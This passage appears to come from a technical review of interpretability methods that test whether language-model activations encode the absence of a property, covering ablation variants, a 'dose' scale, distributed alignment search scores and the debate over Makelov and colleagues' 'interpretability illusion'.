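Li and Janson start from a different question: how well could the network have done without the information in this part? They argue that an ablation can hurt performance in two ways. *Deletion* removes information that the later layers needed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they write the constant

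a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part set to a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over the inputs for the task. In practice, gradient descent improves the constant, starting from the mean. By construction, no other value chosen independently of the input gives a lower average loss.

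They tested this on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. They attribute the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing, because all four remove the same information. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components by importance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from copying activations from matched inputs, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

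That makes optimal ablation a good measure of importance, but a* need not act as "absent". In the AND network, any constant y₁ below 0.938 makes every answer False, which is wrong only for [1, 1]. A constant between 0.938 and about 1.40 makes the answer follow the second property, which is wrong only for [0, 1]. If, as before, 80% of inputs have the first property, independently of the second, then [1, 1] is four times as common as [0, 1]. The best constant is therefore in the upper range if the loss counts wrong answers. Optimal ablation then sets y₁ to a value that acts as "present", while the value from mean ablation on the same inputs acts as "absent".

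To find out what the network would do if the property were absent, researchers should therefore copy activations from inputs that lack it. But Li and Janson point out that building matched inputs takes ingenuity for every new task and may be impossible for some.

### A scale from present to absent

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Take two inputs that differ in a property. Let a be the coordinate for the current input and a′ the coordinate for its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a. Overwriting the coordinate with v then amounts to a *dose* of

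λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the coordinate unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between its original value and the partner's, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value. If the current input has the property and its partner lacks it, +1 corresponds to presence and −1 to absence. Shifting, stretching or reversing the axis doesn't change the ratio, so the same network state always has the same dose.

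For [1, 1] with [0, 1] as its partner, the formula reduces to λ = 2y₁ − 1. Setting y₁ to 0 gives a dose of −1, and the two reference sets give doses of +0.6 and +0.9. In the version that stores z₁, setting the coordinate to 0 gives a dose of +1, which is the same as not intervening.

Zero ablation gives a dose of 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint is 0. Ahmad and colleagues found that the neurons that matter for their task rarely rest at 0. Mean ablation with a balanced reference set gives an average dose of 0, but individual pairs can be far from it because the formula divides by the contrast. The largest dose in Ahmad and colleagues' data had a magnitude of 5.1, well outside the range between the two inputs. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability. A swap from the matched partner gives every pair a known dose of −1.

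Ahmad and colleagues then asked how the rest of a network responds as the dose changes. They gave four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, short factual statements to judge "true" or "false". The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept the pairs each model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. In every model they found a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activation on one statement with its activation on the other statement in the pair removed between 53% and 57% of the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

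Next they set the core to a series of doses. At each dose they measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict, by replacing the direction's value with its value on the partner statement, where the core was at the mirror-image dose. Between −1 and +1, the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and the slope γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions as following this law, but they require only a slope reliably different from zero, which is weaker than a good fit. For two of the 68, a line with a single constant explained less than 10% of the variation.

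Of the 68 directions, 52 had negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues call them *counterweights* and use them to explain *self-repair*, the common finding that when researchers ablate one component, others seem to compensate. On their account, the counterweights don't switch on after the ablation; they already push against the core in the intact network, and they push less when the core's signal weakens. On true statements, one neuron in Gemma lowered the margin for the right answer by 1.42 in the intact model and raised it by 0.47 after a full swap of the core. A deletion experiment measures the effect at only one dose, which nobody chose, so the change looks like a repair.

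The evidence covers one task and one output position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because their weights favor or suppress words about truth, so the share of counterweights may not generalize. They also accept that some components might respond only to ablation. In tests of absence, a small change in the output after an ablation doesn't show that the property was unimportant, because the intervention may have been too weak or the counterweights may have shrunk in response.

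The dose measures where a value lies relative to the activations from two inputs, but the later layers determine the value's effect. A dose of 0 is halfway between the two activations, but its effect need not be neutral. On [1, 1], the AND network switches to False at a dose of about +0.88, so the midpoint already counts as "absent".

### The absent value in distributed alignment search

Like DAS, the dose formula also needs a pair of inputs whose labels are already known. In *Finding Alignments*, Geiger and colleagues define an alignment as assigning each high-level variable a part of the network and a function, τ, that translates that part's activations into the variable's values. They can write down τ directly for the inputs and the output, but they say experimenters must discover and verify it for the variables in between.

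The DAS loss uses τ only for the inputs and outputs, so training yields a subspace but no rule for sorting its activations into "present" and "absent". During a swap, an activation counts as absent because it came from a source input for which the causal model gives the variable its absent value. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) presents this as an argument for copying from real inputs, since the copied states have "meanings determined fully by the input and the high-level model".

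The method in *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) searches for the parts of a network that, when swapped, change the output in the same way as swapping a high-level variable. The result is an *intervention handle*, which specifies which parts to modify and how. Chang et al. stress that a handle is not a map from activations to the variable's values, and that a high IIA supports the match only on the tested pairs.

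Their handles have an adjustable strength, which shows how far apart the two ideas are. For a single coordinate, a handle of strength s writes

base + s × (source − base)

At s = 1 this is an ordinary swap. At s = 0.5 in the AND network, swapping an absent source into a present base sets y₁ to 0.5, and so does swapping a present source into an absent base. The network therefore receives the same value whether the experimenter intends "absent" or "present". When the second property is present, the network outputs False in both cases, so the handle can write "absent" but not "present".

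In the AND network, we can't add the missing map afterwards for every value of y₁. Suppose we call y₁ "present" above some cutoff and "absent" below it. Any cutoff between 0 and 1 agrees with all 16 swaps, because the swaps only write 0 or 1. Writing other values would narrow the choice. On [1, 1] the answer changes at 0.938, so the cutoff would have to be there. But on [1, 0], setting y₁ to 1.5 makes the answer True, while the causal model outputs False whether the first property is present or not, so neither label fits 1.5. A weaker claim still holds, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls *input-restricted* abstraction. It requires the network to match the causal model only under interventions that write values some input produces.

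A stronger claim would be that the network itself sorts the activations in a subspace into two classes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines such a case. A subspace is *behaviorally binary* if it affects the later computation only through the signs of its coordinates. In symbols, with z and z′ as two settings of the subspace and f as the later computation, and with the rest of the activation vector held fixed,

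sign(z) = sign(z′) implies f(z) = f(z′)

Along a behaviorally binary line, values of 0.1 and 50 have the same effect on the rest of the network. If inputs without the property all have negative values, every negative value acts as "absent", so the meaning of "absent" doesn't depend on which sources the experimenter chooses.

The definition is strict, though, and it again depends on where we put the origin. In the AND network, y₁ = 0.2 and y₁ = 1 have the same sign but give different answers when the second property is present, so the line is not behaviorally binary. If we move the origin to 0.938, the line becomes binary for all values of the old y₁ between 0 and 1, whether the second property is present or absent. A better definition for our purposes would allow a boundary anywhere on the line. Finding that boundary in a trained network requires writing values that no input produces, and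 the network's response to those values may not reflect how it computes on real inputs.

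## Experiments on variables that are present or absent

Most experiments copy only activations that real inputs produce. The clearest successes with two-valued variables date from 2023 and involve networks trained for a single task. Results in general-purpose language models are more mixed, and they are poor for removing the carry from an addition, which is a natural test of absence.

### "No match" and "no negation"

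Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, which uses two pairs of shapes. They trained a small three-layer network until it answered perfectly, even for new shapes. Then they searched each layer for two subspaces, one for each pair's "match" variable.

In the first layer, the best subspaces had an IIA of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. Copying groups of neighboring neurons gave 0.60 at best, and copying the neurons that most closely matched the learned subspaces gave 0.73. An experimenter can therefore make the network treat a pair as not matching by setting a subspace, but not by setting the groups of neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried. In the third layer, no subspace scored above 0.53, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

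Geiger and colleagues also tested a causal model whose only variable is the identity of the first shape and which makes all the comparisons in its final step. The model always gives the right answer, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55.

Their other experiment tests a negation. The input is two sentences that differ in one word, and the network has to classify whether the first entails the second. Without a negation, the answer depends only on the two words. "In a taxi" entails "in a car", because every taxi is a car, but "in a car" doesn't entail "in a taxi". A negation reverses this: if people are not playing instruments, they are not playing sitars. The causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Its label is "entails" or "neutral", and changing the negation variable should have these effects:

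| Changed word in the base | Original label | Value written | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| not playing sitars → not playing instruments | neutral | no negation | entails |
| not playing instruments → not playing sitars | entails | no negation | neutral |
| in a taxi → in a car | entails | negation | neutral |
| in a car → in a taxi | neutral | negation | entails |

Writing "no negation" changes the output from "neutral" to "entails" for some sentences and from "entails" to "neutral" for others. A swap that only pushed the output toward one label would fail on one of these groups, so this task is a better test of absence than the AND network, where writing "absent" can only switch the output off.

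Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, until it solved the task perfectly. They swapped subspaces only at the position BERT uses for its final classification. IIA reached 1.00 at layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The closest match among individual neurons scored 0.51. Later layers could still have read the word "not" in the base sentence from other positions, but an IIA of 1.00 means that this almost never affected the label.

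The evidence is narrow, though, because the scores come from the same pairs that DAS trained on and the sentences follow templates. BERT may handle negation differently in ordinary text.

### Two price limits in Alpaca

Wu and colleagues moved on to Alpaca, a language model that nobody had trained specifically for their task. They gave it two price limits and an amount, and told it to answer yes only if the amount lay between the limits. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

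| Variables in the causal model | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The models with yes-or-no variables fit much better than the other two. Their IIA can exceed Alpaca's accuracy because a swap occasionally corrects a wrong answer.

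Suppose the limits are $1.30 and $8.55 and the amount is $3.50. Writing "not above the lower limit" should change the answer from yes to no. If the amount is $1.00, writing "above the lower limit" should change no to yes, since an amount below the lower limit is also below the upper one. As in the AND network, a swap that only pushes the answer toward "no" would give the right answer on every pair where it writes the absent value.

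Wu and colleagues also checked whether the subspaces depend on details of the prompt. A subspace learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well with $2.51 and $5.51, with IIAs of 0.94 and 0.95. The two-limit model's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 when they either added irrelevant text before the prompt or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

These transfer tests matter because DAS can get moderately high scores from networks that have learned nothing. Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on a randomly initialized network with the same architecture as Alpaca. IIA reached 69% at some positions, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer. They also found subspaces that shifted the output to the unrelated words "dog" and "give". But the score fell to 0% in every transfer test and on a second random network.

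Geiger and colleagues ran a similar control on the equality task. DAS did no better than chance in small random networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A very wide layer has so many random directions that some combination happens to affect the output as required. Non-linear alignment maps make this problem much worse. Even with linear subspaces, a high IIA is convincing only if it also holds on inputs that differ from the training pairs.

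### Removing the carry from an addition

The carry is a useful test of absence because its effect on the answer is exact.

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, compare methods for finding the carry on the MIB benchmark and add one of their own. Where DAS needs a complete causal model, theirs needs only a *semantic program*, which lists the answers the variable can produce and states which of them a swap should give. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75, the right sum, and 65, the sum without the carry. Everything else comes from the network's own probabilities. If these are p₁ for 75 and p₂ for 65, the network's *reading* of the carry is

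q₁ = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) and q₂ = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

After the swap, the base should have the source's reading. For example, if the source is an addition without a carry and its no-carry sum gets 95% of the reading, then 65, the base's no-carry sum, should also get 95%. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace to bring the base's reading closer to this target, much as in DAS. Muratore and Mathis admit that a program saves little work for the carry, because anyone who can write down both sums has already solved the problem.

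The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| What the experimenter copies | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random subspace | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| The whole activation vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected dictionary features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| The subspace from DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
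| The subspace from a semantic program | 38 (46) | 52 (64) |

These scores are low compared with those for the position of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, where DAS scores between 84% and 100% at its best layer, depending on the model and the set of questions. On Gemma, DAS does worse than a method that selects individual entries of the activation vector, so a learned subspace is not always the better choice.

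The 26% for a random subspace is probably the share of pairs where the answer should stay the same. If so, and if the other swaps leave those answers unchanged, the best swap succeeds on about 53% of the pairs where the answer should change for Llama, and about 27% for Gemma.

This is difficult partly because an answer consists of several tokens, the pieces of text that a model outputs one at a time. At one layer of Gemma, the swap produced the predicted sum 46.3% of the time. When Muratore and Mathis compared only the probabilities of the two listed sums, the predicted one was more probable 71.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The swap therefore often moves the network toward the no-carry sum, but the network outputs a third number instead.

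Muratore and Mathis also trained an edit that produces either sum on request, without a source input. In Gemma, it gave the requested sum between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the training loss. Copying from the real input whose reading was closest to the request succeeded only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. It may therefore be easier to force the answer that goes with "no carry" than to transfer the network's own state when there is no carry, and only the transfer would count as a test of causation by absence.

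The carry is even harder to control when a model works through a sum step by step. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In every base-source pair, one input had a carry into a particular column and the other did not. Swapping the carry should have changed exactly one digit of the answer, so a swap that does nothing scores 0%.

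On 64 new pairs, Boundless DAS produced the exact predicted answer once (1.6%) in an early version of the model and eight times (12.5%) in the finished one. The subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, so their size is unlikely to be the problem.

The activations do contain some information about the carry. At the end of the prompt, a linear classifier identified it correctly 71% to 74% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then set the coordinate along the classifier's direction to its average for problems with the opposite carry value. For a problem with a carry, this is mean ablation with a reference set of problems without one. The intervention favored the predicted answer no more than equally large moves in random directions did.

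Dalton doesn't conclude that the carry is causally irrelevant. The model may spread it over several positions or encode it non-linearly, or it may add numbers without using anything like a carry variable.

### Four results behind one score

All these IIA scores average over swaps that test different things. For a two-valued variable, the value in the base and the value in the source give four cells, and the total score is the average of the four, weighted by how common each one is:

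IIA = w₁ × IIA₁ + w₂ × IIA₂ + w₃ × IIA₃ + w₄ × IIA₄

Here w is a cell's share of the pairs. In the two cells where base and source have the same value, the causal model's output stays the same. These cells can reveal damage, or other information that the swap carries over by mistake, but they can't show that the swap writes a new value. The direct test of absence is the cell where the variable is present in the base and absent in the source.

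A swap can score well overall even if it always fails when the variable is present in the original input and absent from the source input. For example, a network might represent negation in two places, with later layers treating the sentence as negated if either place indicates it, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate. Swapping only one place can then add a negation but not remove one.

The table compares this case with neuron h₁ from the AND network. Its last column gives the share of pairs in each cell if 10% of sentences contain a negation and the experimenter draws pairs at random.

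| Value in base | Value in source | IIA of neuron h₁ | IIA when swapping one of two places | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 100% | **0%** | 9% |
| absent | present | **75%** | 100% | 9% |
| present | present | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| absent | absent | 100% | 100% | 81% |

On these random pairs, the swap that never removes a negation has an IIA of 91%. If the cells were equally common, its IIA would still be 75%. If every change in the negation reverses the label, as in the BERT task, a swap that does nothing would have an IIA of 82% on the random pairs and 50% on the balanced ones. Comparing the two swaps shows that the first has an effect, but not that it works in only one direction.

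A published score does limit how badly a cell can have failed. If all the errors fell in one cell with share w, that cell's IIA would be

1 − (1 − IIA) / w

or zero if this is negative. For the lower price limit in Alpaca, the total is 0.90. If the four cells were equally common, removing the property could have worked only 60% of the time. For the carry in Llama, with a best score of 65%, any cell that makes up 35% of the pairs or less could have failed every time. The BERT result is much safer, because a score that rounds to 1.00 leaves room for errors on at most 0.5% of pairs.

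None of these studies reports separate results for adding and removing the variable. Geiger and colleagues balanced their data by output label, which doesn't ensure that the four cells are equally common, and Wu and colleagues give only pooled scores. Dalton used equal numbers of pairs that add and remove a carry, but gives one figure for both. Muratore and Mathis don't separate the two directions for the carry either.

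They do break down one multiple-choice result in another way, which shows that an average can hide large differences between cases. Their subspace for the position of the correct option scored 90% overall, but 100% when only the position differed between base and source, 91% when only the option labels differed, and 79% when both differed.

Even the cells where the intervention changes the variable can contain pairs where the output should stay the same, as in the AND network. Muratore and Mathis found an extreme case in a MIB task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names. Changing one of the variables never changes which name is correct, so making no intervention scores 100% for that variable. Their method's score of 99.7% is therefore no evidence that it found the variable. A useful report would give a score for each of the four cells and, within each cell, a separate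 score for pairs where the output should change.

### What a successful subspace carries

Even a subspace that succeeds in all four cells may not carry the variable in the causal model. The swaps may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The subspace may also hold more detailed information from which later layers compute the variable, or a different variable that usually has the same value.

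In the BERT experiment, Geiger and colleagues also looked at the variable for whether the first word entails the second. A subspace could pass the test by holding a yes or no, or by holding the two words and leaving the comparison to later layers, because swapping the whole subspace gives the same output in both cases.

To tell these apart, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned subspace fixed and ran DAS again inside it, looking for a subspace half the size that holds the identity of one word. If the base has "dog" and "animal", copying "poodle" into the second word's place should change the label from "entails" to "neutral". This worked at layer 9, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The original subspace therefore holds the identities of the two words, in what they call a "data structure".

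They also searched the equality network for the identity of the first shape, inside the subspace for "the first pair matches". IIA was 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. They conclude that this network represents equality itself. The only evidence for this is a failed search, but the search for the first shape's identity also failed across the whole first layer.

"Absent" means different things in the two networks. The equality network seems to have already computed "no match" by the first layer. In BERT, "no entailment" covers many word pairs, which the network groups together only in later layers. Geiger and colleagues didn't run the test on the negation variable, so we don't know whether that subspace encodes only whether negation is present or something more detailed.

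*Arithmetic in the Wild* gives another example, using variables with more than two values. Llama had to answer questions such as which month comes six months after August. DAS found a subspace for the resulting month with an IIA near 100%. Six months after March and nine months after December are both September, so a subspace that held only the resulting month would have the same value for both questions.

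The researchers combined this subspace with the one for ordinary sums and copied its contents from month questions into addition problems. Month questions with the same answer but different sums made Llama output different numbers, such as 9 and 21. The subspace therefore held the sum before Llama converted it to a month.

Extra detail in the activations doesn't refute a causal model, since many activations can represent the same value of a variable. But it is one reason interventions using two sources that both lack a property may write different activations into the network.

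A subspace that holds a different variable is a more serious problem. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, applied DAS to three language models judging whether arithmetic statements were correct. It found a subspace for "arithmetic truth" that could steer wrong answers toward right ones. On new samples, however, a classifier for the truth did no better than chance when applied to this subspace, while a classifier for the model's own answer made no errors. Both results can hold only if the models' answers on those samples didn't correlate with the truth. The subspace held the answer the model was going to give.

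DAS can confuse a statement's truth with the model's answer because the two coincide whenever the model is right. To separate them, we need sources that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model judges the true statement "37 + 45 = 82" to be false. Copying the subspace from this source should write "true" if the subspace holds the truth, and "false" if it holds the model's answer. But researchers often discard inputs that the model gets wrong, which removes the pairs they need to distinguish the two variables.

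Muratore and Mathis's experiment on science questions with four options included 111 test pairs in which Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. When they trained the subspace on Gemma's own probabilities, the swap transferred the wrong answer in 86% of these pairs, compared with 72% when they trained it on the correct answers. Training a subspace on correct answers therefore doesn't prevent it from carrying the answer that the model favors.

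For arithmetic truth, the absent value is "not true". Writing this value into the subspace from *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* makes the models answer "false", but doesn't test whether that answer depends on the statement being false. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they corrected their mistakes without using this subspace.

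## Swaps that imitate absence through another pathway

A subspace swap can produce the predicted output every time and still leave the tested property's signal in place. Makelov and colleagues note that researchers use subspace swaps both to change a network's behavior and to find where it represents a feature, and that a swap can change the behavior without locating the feature. They call this an *interpretability illusion*. In a test of absence, an experimenter who means to remove a property may only cancel its effect.

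### A direction made of two ineffective parts

A swap along a direction changes the output only if the base and the source have different coordinates along it and the later layers respond to changes along it. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated parts. One part is *causally disconnected*. Changing it never affects the output, although it may still track the property. The other part is *dormant*. It hardly varies between ordinary inputs, so swapping it alone has almost no effect, but an unusual value would change the output. A swap along the sum of the two moves both, so the difference in the disconnected part pushes the dormant part to a value it never normally has.

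A network with three hidden units, adapted from their paper, shows the arithmetic. Let x be 1 if a property is present and 0 if it is absent. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

2h₂ + h₃ = 2 × 0 + x = x

The first unit tracks the property but doesn't affect the output. The second unit has a large weight but is always 0, so the third unit alone determines the output.

Now take the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. The base has x = 1, so its state is (1, 0, 1) and its coordinate along **v** is about 0.71. The source has x = 0, so its coordinate is 0. The swap gives

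h′ = (1, 0, 1) + (0 − 0.71) × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 1)

and the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The network answers as if the property were absent, but the third unit is still 1.

For every pair with x in the base and x′ in the source, the swapped state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′. The IIA is therefore 100%, and the swap produces "present" as reliably as "absent". Scoring each of the four combinations of base and source values separately would also give 100%.

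Other swaps with the same base and source give these results:

| What we swap | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | **0** |
| The plane of the first two units | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Swapping the whole plane does nothing, even though the plane contains **v**, because the swap gives the second unit its ordinary value of 0. Makelov and colleagues also prove that an equal mix of the two parts is the most effective. If **v** makes an angle α with the disconnected part, the push on the dormant part is proportional to sin α × cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. Gradient descent can find such a mix even if the training objective doesn't specify one.

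### Removing a cause and counteracting it

Swapping the third unit removes the 1 it adds to the output. After a swap along **v**, the third unit still adds 1, but the second unit subtracts 1 and cancels it. Similarly, a kitchen scale reads zero when it is empty, and also when a bag of flour is on it but someone pulls the bag upward with a force equal to its weight.

A claim about absence concerns what the network does when nothing signals the property. Suppose we claim that a review gets a positive score partly because it contains no negation. To test this, we need a state in which the later layers receive no negation signal. A swap that cancels the signal instead leaves the negation signal in place and adds an opposing one, a combination that may never occur on a real input. It shows that we can produce the positive score, but not that the lack of a negation normally contributes to it.

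The two kinds of swap can also have different side effects. If another part of the network reads the third unit, that part will still respond to the property after a swap along **v**. A correct output therefore doesn't establish that the property's signal is gone. Even the near-perfect IIA for the negation variable in BERT doesn't establish this, since the three-unit network gets a perfect score by cancellation.

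A swap can also disturb a cancellation that already exists. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example with the output

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every ordinary input, h₁ and h₂ are equal, so only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Swapping only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y to −1, matching the source, even though h₃ and h₄, which normally determine y, haven't changed. The researchers consider such an exact balance unlikely in real networks.

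### The experiment on GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model has to complete with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Earlier research had worked out much of how GPT-2 does this. Four attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The signal travels through the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. The MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons, lies between the two groups of heads but had no known role in the task.

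Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word. They swapped the activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A successful swap should make GPT-2 prefer the repeated name. They measured how much each swap reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name and how often it reversed that preference. A 100% reduction means that no preference was left on average.

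They also repeated each swap without the disconnected part of the direction. This part is easy to identify in the MLP because the neurons affect the rest of the network only through an output matrix, so any direction that this matrix maps to zero is disconnected. For the residual stream, they approximated the disconnected part with the directions that don't affect the later name-copying heads.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Preference reversed |
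|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves much like **v** in the three-unit network. Most of its effect depends on a part that doesn't reach the later layers, and swapping all the neurons slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also found that what the MLP adds to the residual stream normally hardly depends on the order of the names, but does after a swap along this direction.

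Another test applied DAS to an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The learned direction reduced the preference even more than the original direction did. An MLP with random weights can't have learned anything about names, so the effect must depend mainly on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads.

The residual-stream direction is their example of a success. It keeps most of its effect without the disconnected part. Also, only the four heads in layers 7 and 8 contributed differently to this direction depending on the order of the names, as the earlier research would predict. At that layer and position, the signal must pass through the residual stream but can bypass the MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks.

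Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common in MLPs that lie between two communicating components, though their argument is informal. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Some of these directions will track whatever information the residual stream carries. The output matrix can also usually write any direction in the residual stream, including one that the MLP never writes on the task. Such an MLP therefore usually meets both conditions for the illusion.

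Their second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS found a direction in an MLP where a swap could replace one answer with the other. The effect again disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, and swapping the entire MLP did almost nothing.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The group includes the main developers of DAS, and Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of the paper they criticize.

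They argue first that good explanations can meet the definition too. They take the third unit of the three-unit network, which clearly carries x, and remove its disconnected part. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so every direction perpendicular to them is disconnected. The third unit's direction splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

where (0, −0.4, 0.8) is the disconnected part. The network copies any number, so let x be 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Swapping the third unit gives 5. Using only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), Wu and colleagues get 1.8, which is a fifth of the full change. The test would therefore reject the correct answer.

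But this number depends on the vector's length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaling it to (0, 0.89, 0.45) gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vectors and say that this makes the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy.

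Even after rescaling, the misleading direction **v** also passes the test, because this network's output depends on only one direction and the rescaled remainders are therefore the same. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones here, but not for the reason they give. In a real MLP, where the output has hundreds of dimensions, the remainders can differ, so the test is more informative.

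Their more general argument is that the directions in which inputs move a network's activations need not be perpendicular to the directions that have no effect on later layers. In the three-unit network, inputs move the state along (1, 0, 1), although the first unit doesn't affect the output. An accurate description of how activations vary will therefore often include a part that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

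They also find the experiments unconvincing. GPT-2 solves the name task about 92% of the time, but the MLP direction reversed the model's preference in only 4.2% of cases. When they repeated the experiment, IIA was 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, which they interpret as a failure to find anything in the MLP. They add that the measured reduction in preference can look large even when behavior doesn't change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured reduction is about 50%.

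Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Several components contribute to the answer, so changing one may affect it without reversing it. In the reply's own results, DAS scored 0% on every individual head in layer 8 but about 48% on their combined output. A score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a component does not contribute.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A causal model that always returns the source's answer would fit such a result, and many directions could produce it. Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained directions probably wouldn't work for other facts.

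### Where the dispute stands

The two groups agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what a successful swap should show. The pathway may not matter for testing whether a subspace can control an output, but it matters a great deal for testing whether the absence of a property normally causes that output. For the second test, Makelov and colleagues' concern applies whether or not we call the result an illusion.

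Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing each learned swap with a swap of the entire activation vector at the same place. The full swap involves no training, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. The MLP direction is suspect by this standard, because swapping it reduced the preference by 46.7% while the full swap slightly increased it.

A part can have a larger effect than the whole because the remaining parts may push the output in the opposite direction. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the three-unit network, this holds exactly for changes of any size. Writing "absent" along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by −1, along (1, −1, 0)/√2 by +1, and along the third unit by −1. These changes sum to −1, which is the effect of a full swap.

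In that example, the comparison can't expose the misleading direction, because the direction has exactly the same effect as the full swap. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues defend has a larger effect than the full swap, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out both cases and stress that their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the variable.

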